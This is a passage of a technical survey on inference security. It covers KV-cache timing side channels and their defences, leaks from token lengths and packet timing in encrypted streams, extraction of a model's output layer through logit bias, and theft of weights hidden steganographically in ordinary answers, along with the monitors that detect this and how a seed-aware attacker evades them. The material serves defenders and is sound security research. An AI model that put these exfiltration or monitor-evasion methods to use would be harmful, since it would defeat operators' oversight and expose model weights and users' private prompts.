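The operator derives the salt σ from a server secret and the customer's identity. Even if an attacker sends the same prompt as the victim, the hashes differ and the server finds no match. The software that authenticates customers should set the salt, because if customers could choose it, an attacker might be able to use the victim's.

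An application developer who can't change the server can get a similar result by putting a long random customer code at the start of every prompt. The code must stay secret, because an attacker who knows it can include it in the guesses.

Salting takes about a microsecond, but it stops the server from reusing cached prefixes that customers have in common. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), which introduces the SafeKV system, separate caches increased time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9% for a 13-billion-weight model and 8.3 to 38.9% for a 70-billion-weight model. Yan and Zhang measured an increase of 44 to 46% on a 14-billion-weight model, but Gu and colleagues expect little loss because different users rarely send long matching prompts.

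That expectation holds for some services but not others. In one collection of chatbot conversations, the SafeKV paper found that 25% of the cache could be reused between users and 7% within a single user's requests. In a set of task prompts, the figures were 63% and 0%. An operator can measure this overlap from request logs before deciding whether separating users' caches would lose too much reuse.

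KVGov, Addagada's system, would recover much of the loss by applying the salt only where customers' prompts begin to differ. Extrapolating from the A100 measurements, he estimates that with a common system prompt of 2,000 tokens and 119 private tokens, the server would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing, but he did not test this. He measured the timing leak on real hardware but evaluated the defence only in simulation. The argument for salting doesn't depend on the simulation, since hashes with different secret salts practically never match. But salting only part of the prompt leaves the common part open to timing attacks, so it is unsuitable if the system prompt is a trade secret.

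A salt has no effect on semantic caches because they match prompts by similar meaning rather than by equal hashes. The operator has to keep a separate index for each customer instead.

### Sharing only what seems safe

In *CachePrune*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose sharing the cache of all text except sensitive items, such as names and account numbers, which a detector marks. The server can share the cache of the remaining text even when that text appears at a different position in the next prompt. In a set of prompts built from retrieved documents, the detector marked only 0.2% of the text as sensitive.

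An attacker can't test a guess about a word whose cache the server never shares. But CachePrune protects only the words that the detector recognises, and an attacker may infer others from the surrounding text. When the team tested such inference, the attacker recovered 2.2% of sensitive items exactly, and 6.4% by a measure that counts answers with the same meaning. Traces of a name removed from a cache may also remain in the cache of later words, as KV-Repurpose's experiment with a family name suggests. An operator should test for these traces separately by asking the model for the missing name.

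CacheSolidarity detects attacks from how users reuse cached prefixes, not from what the prompts mean. It records which user created each prefix, flags prefixes that other users reuse suspiciously, and stops sharing beyond them. It turns this protection off when cache hits and misses take about the same time. The protection makes it harder to reconstruct a prompt step by step, but it seems less suited to stopping someone who checks a single complete guess, because it reacts to reuse that has already happened.

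### Delaying the answer

Mirage lets customers share the cache but delays answers to suspicious requests. It counts how many different continuations each account has tried after a sensitive prefix. By default, the account gets one fast answer. After that, Mirage makes every answer take about as long as a cache miss.

Yan and Zhang assume an attacker who sees the whole stream of replies to their own requests, including the time between tokens. Mirage delays every token by the same amount, because if it delayed only the first, the tokens produced in the meantime would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. It also shuffles the order of replies to requests sent together, which stops attacks like PromptPeek. The GPU does no additional work and can serve other customers during the delay.

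A trained classifier could still tell delayed hits from real misses slightly better than chance, which Yan and Zhang convert to at most 0.06 bits of leaked information per probe. A larger weakness is that each authenticated account is allowed one answer without the delay. That answer reveals little about an unknown password, but it is enough to check whether a particular patient's record is in the cache, and an attacker with 100 accounts gets 100 such checks. Setting the allowance to zero removes this weakness but increases the typical TTFT for a legitimate sensitive request from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

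| Defence | Evidence | Performance | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches or full salting | 0–1.0% attack success in Yan and Zhang's tests | TTFT 2–46% higher, depending on model and workload | Users who share a cache or salt |
| CachePrune | Prototype on vLLM | TTFT up to 4.5 times lower than without sharing | Sensitive text that the detector misses |
| CacheSolidarity | Prototype on vLLM | Up to 30% lower latency than with separate caches | Possibly a single complete guess |
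| KVGov with partial salting | Leak measured on an A100, defence simulated | Estimated to keep 93% of the benefit of sharing in one example | The common prefix and semantic caches |
| Mirage | At most 0.4% attack success on three models | TTFT within 1.5% of normal for public prompts, about 420 ms during an attack | The first guess from each account |

For medical, legal or financial services, full separation is the best starting point because it doesn't depend on recognising secrets or attackers. The other systems are more useful where customers share long public texts and the operator has measured how much separation would slow the service.

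### What packet sizes reveal

A network observer can see a customer's encrypted traffic but can't send guesses to that customer's cache. The host operator can see this traffic too, even when the model runs in a confidential VM, because the VM's packets pass through the host.

Chat services usually stream an answer as the model produces it. Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so if each message contains one token, an observer can subtract that number to get the token's length. The answer "You have a mild infection" would appear as tokens of 3, 5, 2, 5 and 10 characters, counting spaces. Many sentences fit these lengths, but some are much more likely than others, especially when the preceding sentences narrow down the subject.

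In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a model to turn such sequences back into text. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), they reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and inferred the topic of 55%.

An observer can also use timing to identify a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers on packet sizes and arrival times to distinguish conversations about money laundering from other traffic. They tested 28 models from major providers. For many of them, the classifier found only 5 to 20% of the target conversations, but every conversation it flagged was on the topic, even when only one in 10,000 conversations was.

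That precision matters for surveillance. At this ratio, a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every conversation on the topic. With no false alarms, an observer can act on every flagged conversation, even if the classifier misses most conversations on the topic.

### Timing patterns from speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can make the timing more revealing. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the text is predictable, the large model accepts the whole draft and several tokens arrive at once, but if it contains an unusual name, most of the draft is rejected and perhaps only one token arrives. The pattern of long and short bursts therefore depends on the text, even if every packet has the same size.

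Gu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that exploited these delays. In one, Carlini and Nasr distinguished topics such as medical advice and coding with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On commercial services, they could identify the user's language or tell specific messages apart.

### Padding, batching and steady streams

After these disclosures, several providers began adding random text to each streamed message. OpenAI and Microsoft Azure put it in an extra field that the user's software ignores. Microsoft, assessing its own service, no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure. McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding, batching and dummy packets each weakened the attack but did not fully stop it.

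Padding every message to the same size hides token lengths better than random padding, which an observer can partly average out over many messages. It uses little extra bandwidth, since an English token has about four characters and padding each one to 32 bytes adds about 28 bytes, or 28 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. An observer can still see how many messages are sent and when.

Batching sends several tokens in one message, so the observer learns only their combined length. At 50 tokens a second, batches of ten delay the first token of each batch by nearly 0.2 seconds, which makes the text appear in jumps. Sending the whole answer at once hides the lengths of individual tokens and the gaps between them, but the user waits about 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, and the observer still learns its total length.

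To hide the bursts from speculative decoding, the server can send equal-sized messages at a fixed rate, adding dummy messages when no token is ready. The rate has to be slow enough for the model to keep up, so the user loses some of speculative decoding's speedup. Turning off speculative decoding also removes the bursts, but the user then loses the entire speedup.

### A timing test for operators

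An operator can adapt the audit by Gu and colleagues to check whether customers can detect each other's prompts:

1. Create two test accounts that belong to different customers.
2. For a possible hit, send a random 5,000-token prompt from the first account. Then send a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens from the second account and record its TTFT.
3. For a certain miss, send a completely new random prompt from the second account and record its TTFT.
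4. Collect 250 measurements of each kind in random order, with new text every time.
5. Compare the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and report a leak if the p-value is below 10⁻⁸.

This test finds the time t at which the two sets differ most:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) and F_miss(t) are the shares of possible hits and certain misses that received their first token by time t. With 250 measurements of each kind, the threshold corresponds to a D of about 0.27. The operator would report a leak if, for example, 60% of the possible hits but only 30% of the certain misses received their first token within 100 milliseconds.

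Gu and colleagues chose a strict threshold to avoid accusing a provider wrongly, so their test can miss a weak leak. If response times follow a bell curve, the difference of 0.21 standard deviations that Abu Bakar measured under load gives a D of only about 0.08, and the operator would need roughly 2,600 measurements of each kind to detect it. The test should therefore run on a quiet server as well as a busy one. If the provider has many servers with separate caches, the first account may have to send each prompt up to 25 times to reach enough of them. Gu and colleagues paid at most $8.44 for a test of that size.

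A negative result needs a control, so the operator should first run the test with one account in both roles, which should reveal the cache if caching is on. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times, even though DeepSeek's replies reported cache hits. Addagada also checks the server's counters to confirm that supposed misses are real, and rejects a run if more than 5% of the tokens in those supposed misses came from the cache.

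This test covers response times but not the order of replies. To test the order, the operator can send repeated batches of guesses, each with one correct guess in a random position, and count how often the correct guess gets the first reply. If the order reveals nothing, this should happen about one time in ten with batches of ten. A system such as Mirage needs a longer test with many guesses after the same prefix, because its protection starts only after an initial unprotected answer.

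To test whether encrypted traffic reveals a prompt's topic, the operator can record encrypted answers to equal numbers of questions on two topics, train a classifier on half of the recordings, and test it on the rest. Accuracy clearly above 50% means that packet sizes or timing still reveal the topic. Repeating the test with only the sizes, then only the times, shows whether to change the padding or the sending rate.

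## Limiting what the model's outputs reveal about its weights

A model's answers can reveal its weights even when the operator has encrypted every file, link and memory. A customer with ordinary API access can calculate part of the model from the token scores that some services return. An attacker who has taken over the inference server can hide weights, piece by piece, in answers that look normal. The operator can make the first attack much harder by returning less detail. The second attack could leak the whole model, so the operator has to limit how much data leaves the server and check that the model produced the answers.

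According to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, distillation trains an imitation on a model's answers, which copies the model's behaviour but does not recover its weights. The briefing also cites NIST as saying that attackers usually automate distillation on a large scale.

### Calculating the output layer from token scores

To score every token in the vocabulary, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state g by an output matrix W. The scores z are called logits:

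z = Wg

In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit vector z has 128,256 numbers, but the final hidden vector g has only 4,096. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used this difference to find the hidden size of commercial models and copy the output layers of two of them.

For example, suppose a toy model has four tokens, a hidden size of two, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

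| Prompt | Hidden state, which the attacker can't see | Logits, which the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| C | (4, 3) | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The logits for C are the sum of those for A and B. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because every hidden state is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The attacker concludes that the hidden size is two. With a real model, the attacker collects sets of logits until each new set is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding makes this point harder to identify, but on the open model Pythia-1.4B the number of independent sets clearly stopped growing at 2,048, its true hidden size.

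The logits for A and B, written as two columns, form a four-row matrix equal to WG, where W is the output layer and the columns of G are the two hidden states. The attacker therefore learns only the product of W and an unknown matrix, much as cached keys reveal only a product of two secret matrices. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits alone can't determine W exactly in a standard transformer. If the developer stores weights in 4 or 8 bits, few choices of G would give a W with correctly rounded values, but finding the right one is computationally hard in general.

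Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. By changing which tokens reached the top five, an attacker could read four new scores per query and assemble the full list.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the layer |
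|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed all five sizes. Carlini and colleagues write that copying the layer also worked on all five models, but their results table lists that attack as not carried out on the last three. For ada and babbage, the typical error per weight was at most 0.0007 after they corrected for the unknown matrix, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix in their tests on open models.

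The output layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 525 million weights, about 6.5% of the model, and the share is generally smaller in larger models. A thief can't run the model with this layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers below it, because of the model's non-linear steps, and they found no immediate practical consequences of the theft. But a competitor can get some idea of the model's total size from its hidden size.

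### What providers can withhold

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Removing logit bias stops every version of the attack in their paper, but some customers use it to control the format or style of answers. A list of forbidden tokens would meet some of these needs without revealing scores.

Hiding the probabilities while keeping logit bias only slows the attack. The most efficient version without probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the version used on OpenAI's models. A provider can also block requests that use both logit bias and probabilities, or add noise to the scores, though noise may make them less useful. Query limits work only if the provider counts queries across accounts, since an attacker can open many.

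Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, checked three providers' documentation in August 2026. Anthropic's Messages API had no field for token probabilities, and OpenAI's feature list for GPT-5.6 didn't mention them. Google had marked its controls for them as deprecated for Gemini 3.x.

A developer can test whether an API reveals their model's hidden size by trying to measure it through the API and comparing the result with the true value.

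### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the inference server doesn't need token scores, because the server holds the weights. The difficulty is getting the weights out unnoticed. A language model can usually word an answer in many ways, and a compromised server can hide data in the choice of words. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the attacker receives the answers through ordinary customer accounts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that filters for strange strings or improbable wording catch only crude attempts.

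Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how many days T such a theft takes and how likely it is to succeed:

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

P(success) = (1 − p)^T

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is how many times smaller the attacker can make it. E is the number of bits sent to each account per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The chance of detection on any one day is p.

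Compressing the weights therefore makes the theft both faster and less likely to be noticed. Suppose a theft would take 160 days and the operator has a 1% chance of noticing it each day. The attacker would succeed 20% of the time. If the attacker first makes the weights 16 times smaller, the theft takes 10 days and succeeds 90% of the time.

Compressed models normally have to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per weight, retrained it on a billion tokens, and lost only 1.6% on the knowledge test MMLU. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold. They base that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is much weaker evidence than testing a repaired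 model.

One comparison of defences favours a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It requires few resources and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the theft.

### Recomputing answers with a known seed

An operator can check whether the server picked its output tokens as intended. The software picks each token using pseudorandom numbers. A starting value called the seed determines these numbers, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the choice.

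Suppose the model gives "sofa" a probability of 60% and "couch" 40%, and the software picks "sofa" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.25, an honest server must return "sofa". A server that returns "couch" has departed from the procedure, even though the word fits. But if the number is 0.59999, a tiny rounding difference between two machines could change the choice.

In the system proposed by Rinberg and colleagues, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server rechecks a random sample. The server processes each prompt and its finished answer together, as in prefill, and gets the probabilities for every position in one pass, which takes less GPU time than generating the answer again.

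An attacker who wants to avoid detection can use only tokens that the checker would accept. If it accepts n tokens at a given position, that position can carry at most log₂ n bits of hidden data, so two acceptable tokens can carry one bit. In the paper's experiments, rounding made more than one token acceptable at about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of those positions, an answer could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token. The paper also includes a bound that should be tighter, but its printed formula gives 0.86 bits with the same values, so the formula probably contains an error.

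On the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a service that sends a terabyte of answers a day, this raises the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200, assuming the attacker receives every answer but can't compress the weights. With 16-fold compression, 200 days becomes less than two weeks.

The false-positive rate is unclear. It is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any.

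The bound also holds only if the attacker cannot alter the logs, predict which answers the operator will check, or take over the checking server. That server needs its own copy of the weights, so it must be at least as well protected as the inference servers. The check does not cover side channels such as response times. An attacker may also be able to find prompts that leave more choices open than the 500 ordinary chatbot prompts used in the experiments.

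### Combining weak evidence from many answers

A single mismatch is poor evidence because honest servers produce mismatches too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. A patient attacker can hide among these mismatches. An operator who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every answer will also eventually get a false alarm.

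Their method, published in October 2026, keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The operator first measures how often honest answers contain such a mismatch and sets q to a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The monitor chooses λ using only earlier answers, and sets it to zero unless mismatches have been more frequent than q.

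Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is at its maximum, 2.5 in this case. A suspicious answer triples the score, and any other answer halves it. If an honest server produces suspicious answers 20% of the time, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the operator watches.

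The full system averages seven such scores. Each uses a different threshold for how clearly the correct token should have won, because rounding rarely changes a clear win. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, including 0.5% for a faulty estimate of q. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software match those used to measure q. The operator must also be sure that the server was honest when q was measured.

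In all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four models, the monitor caught an attacker who couldn't see the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic. An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch because they can restrict the changes to places where rounding could explain them. The table shows how often the monitor detected this attacker within 250 answers at three rates of hidden data.

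| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor almost always failed on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest answers contained more mismatches that rounding near a tie doesn't explain. Four models are too few to show that the architecture was the cause. The tests processed one request at a time, while commercial servers process many together, which Rinberg and colleagues call the most common source of rounding differences. An attacker might therefore be harder to detect on a busy server, and an operator needs to measure q under normal load.

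Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried a simpler alarm that uses Rinberg and colleagues' token categories and goes off at the first token classed as dangerous. It missed the attacker who couldn't see the seed and raised a false alarm in nearly every honest run. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from several tokens, so this result is stronger evidence against the simple alarm than against recomputing answers.

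Keeping the seed away from the server's token-choosing software would help, but an attacker who controls the whole server may get it anyway. Withholding token probabilities from customers also helps, because the receiver in these tests needed them to decode the hidden data. An attacker could still use a slower code that works from the text alone. To test a monitor, an operator can have a spare server hide random data in its answers at a known rate and count how many answers it sends before the monitor raises an alarm.

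### How much an undetected leak can carry

Suppose an attacker can hide 0.03 bits per token without being caught, as on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| What the attacker wants | Size in bits | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| One 256-bit key | 256 | About 8,500 |
| The 131 data keys for Llama-3-70B's encrypted files | 33,536 | About 1.1 million |
| A 1 TB model, compressed 16-fold | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| A 1 TB model, uncompressed | 8 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |

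A terabyte of English text is about 250 billion tokens. A service that sends this much each day would take almost three years to leak the uncompressed model and 67 days to leak the compressed one, even if every answer went to the attacker. If the attacker's accounts received 1% of the answers, leaking the compressed model would take 18 years.

Recomputing answers can make bulk theft very slow, but it gives little protection to small secrets such as keys, passwords or a short passage from another user's prompt. A key fits into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and an attacker who has already copied the encrypted weight files needs only their keys. The server should therefore wipe these keys once it has loaded the model.

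### Limits on accounts and on the whole building

Many services limit how many tokens each customer can receive. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages a day, or about 6,700 tokens. At 0.03 bits per token, each account leaks 200 bits a day, and a million accounts would need almost seven years to collect a compressed copy of the 1 TB model. Without a check on the answers, a server might hide one bit per token, and the same accounts would need only 75 days. Images, audio and video offer more room for hidden data, so a limit based on text doesn't carry over to them.

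A network egress limit instead caps all data leaving a data centre or a protected part of it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB gets out, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. The operator doesn't have to detect the attack or know which accounts belong to the attacker.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this cap around the machines that hold the weights. They acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must be sent out. Compression weakens the cap. At one megabit a second, compressing a 1 TB model 16-fold cuts the time needed to send it out from three months to less than six days.

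For even the compressed copy to take five years, the operator would need to cap output at about 3,200 bits a second. Plain English text uses about 32 bits per token, so this allows 100 tokens a second, enough for two conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A cap this strict may suit a small research team, but a public chatbot could not operate under it.

Operators can serve more conversations within the allowance by sending less data for each one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before sending them. Text also compresses much better than weights do. If compression reduced each token to four bits, the same allowance would cover about 16 conversations instead of two. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also outlines a layered design in which the most capable model only answers questions from a weaker one, within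 a strict limit on bits. The weaker model writes the full text for the user under a looser limit.

### A data centre built for secrecy

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes data centers designed from the start to protect trained models at SL5. Each would have strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically restrict data to one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components and the protocols between the parts.

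A one-way link prevents an intruder from using an incoming connection to pull data out. But customers need answers, so there must also be an outgoing connection, and a compromised server could hide data in whatever it sends. A building with one-way links therefore still needs a limit on its output.

RAND accepts restrictions that most commercial services could not work with, including limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a similar design in which users tolerate delays and interruptions, the equipment is custom-built, and few people work on site. Comer works at RAND, but it is unclear from the slides whether the two designs belong to the same project. Comer and Young also argue that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

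RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build such centres today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. It still calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim has not yet been tested in a working centre.

| Measure | What it limits | Burden on the service | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
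| Token limit per account | Data sent to one customer | Heavy users run into it | Small secrets, or more through many accounts |
| Recomputing answers | Hidden data per token | A trusted second server and complete logs | Small secrets, and more where rounding gives cover |
| Network egress limit | All data leaving by network | A ceiling on all answers together | Anything small enough to fit under the cap |
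| Secure inference data centre | Connections, software changes and physical access | Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access | Data hidden in permitted answers |

### What developers say they use

API restrictions are the best-documented measures because any customer can check them. Egress limits are harder to check from outside, so the evidence for them is mostly the developer's own word. Anthropic announced preliminary controls on egress bandwidth in May 2025, when it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It also says it can use confidential inference to help protect weights, without confirming that the system is in service.

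Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, but this doesn't show that either company follows it. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether a developer limits egress should ask for the size of the cap, the model's size after strong compression, and the results of an attempt to send random data out.
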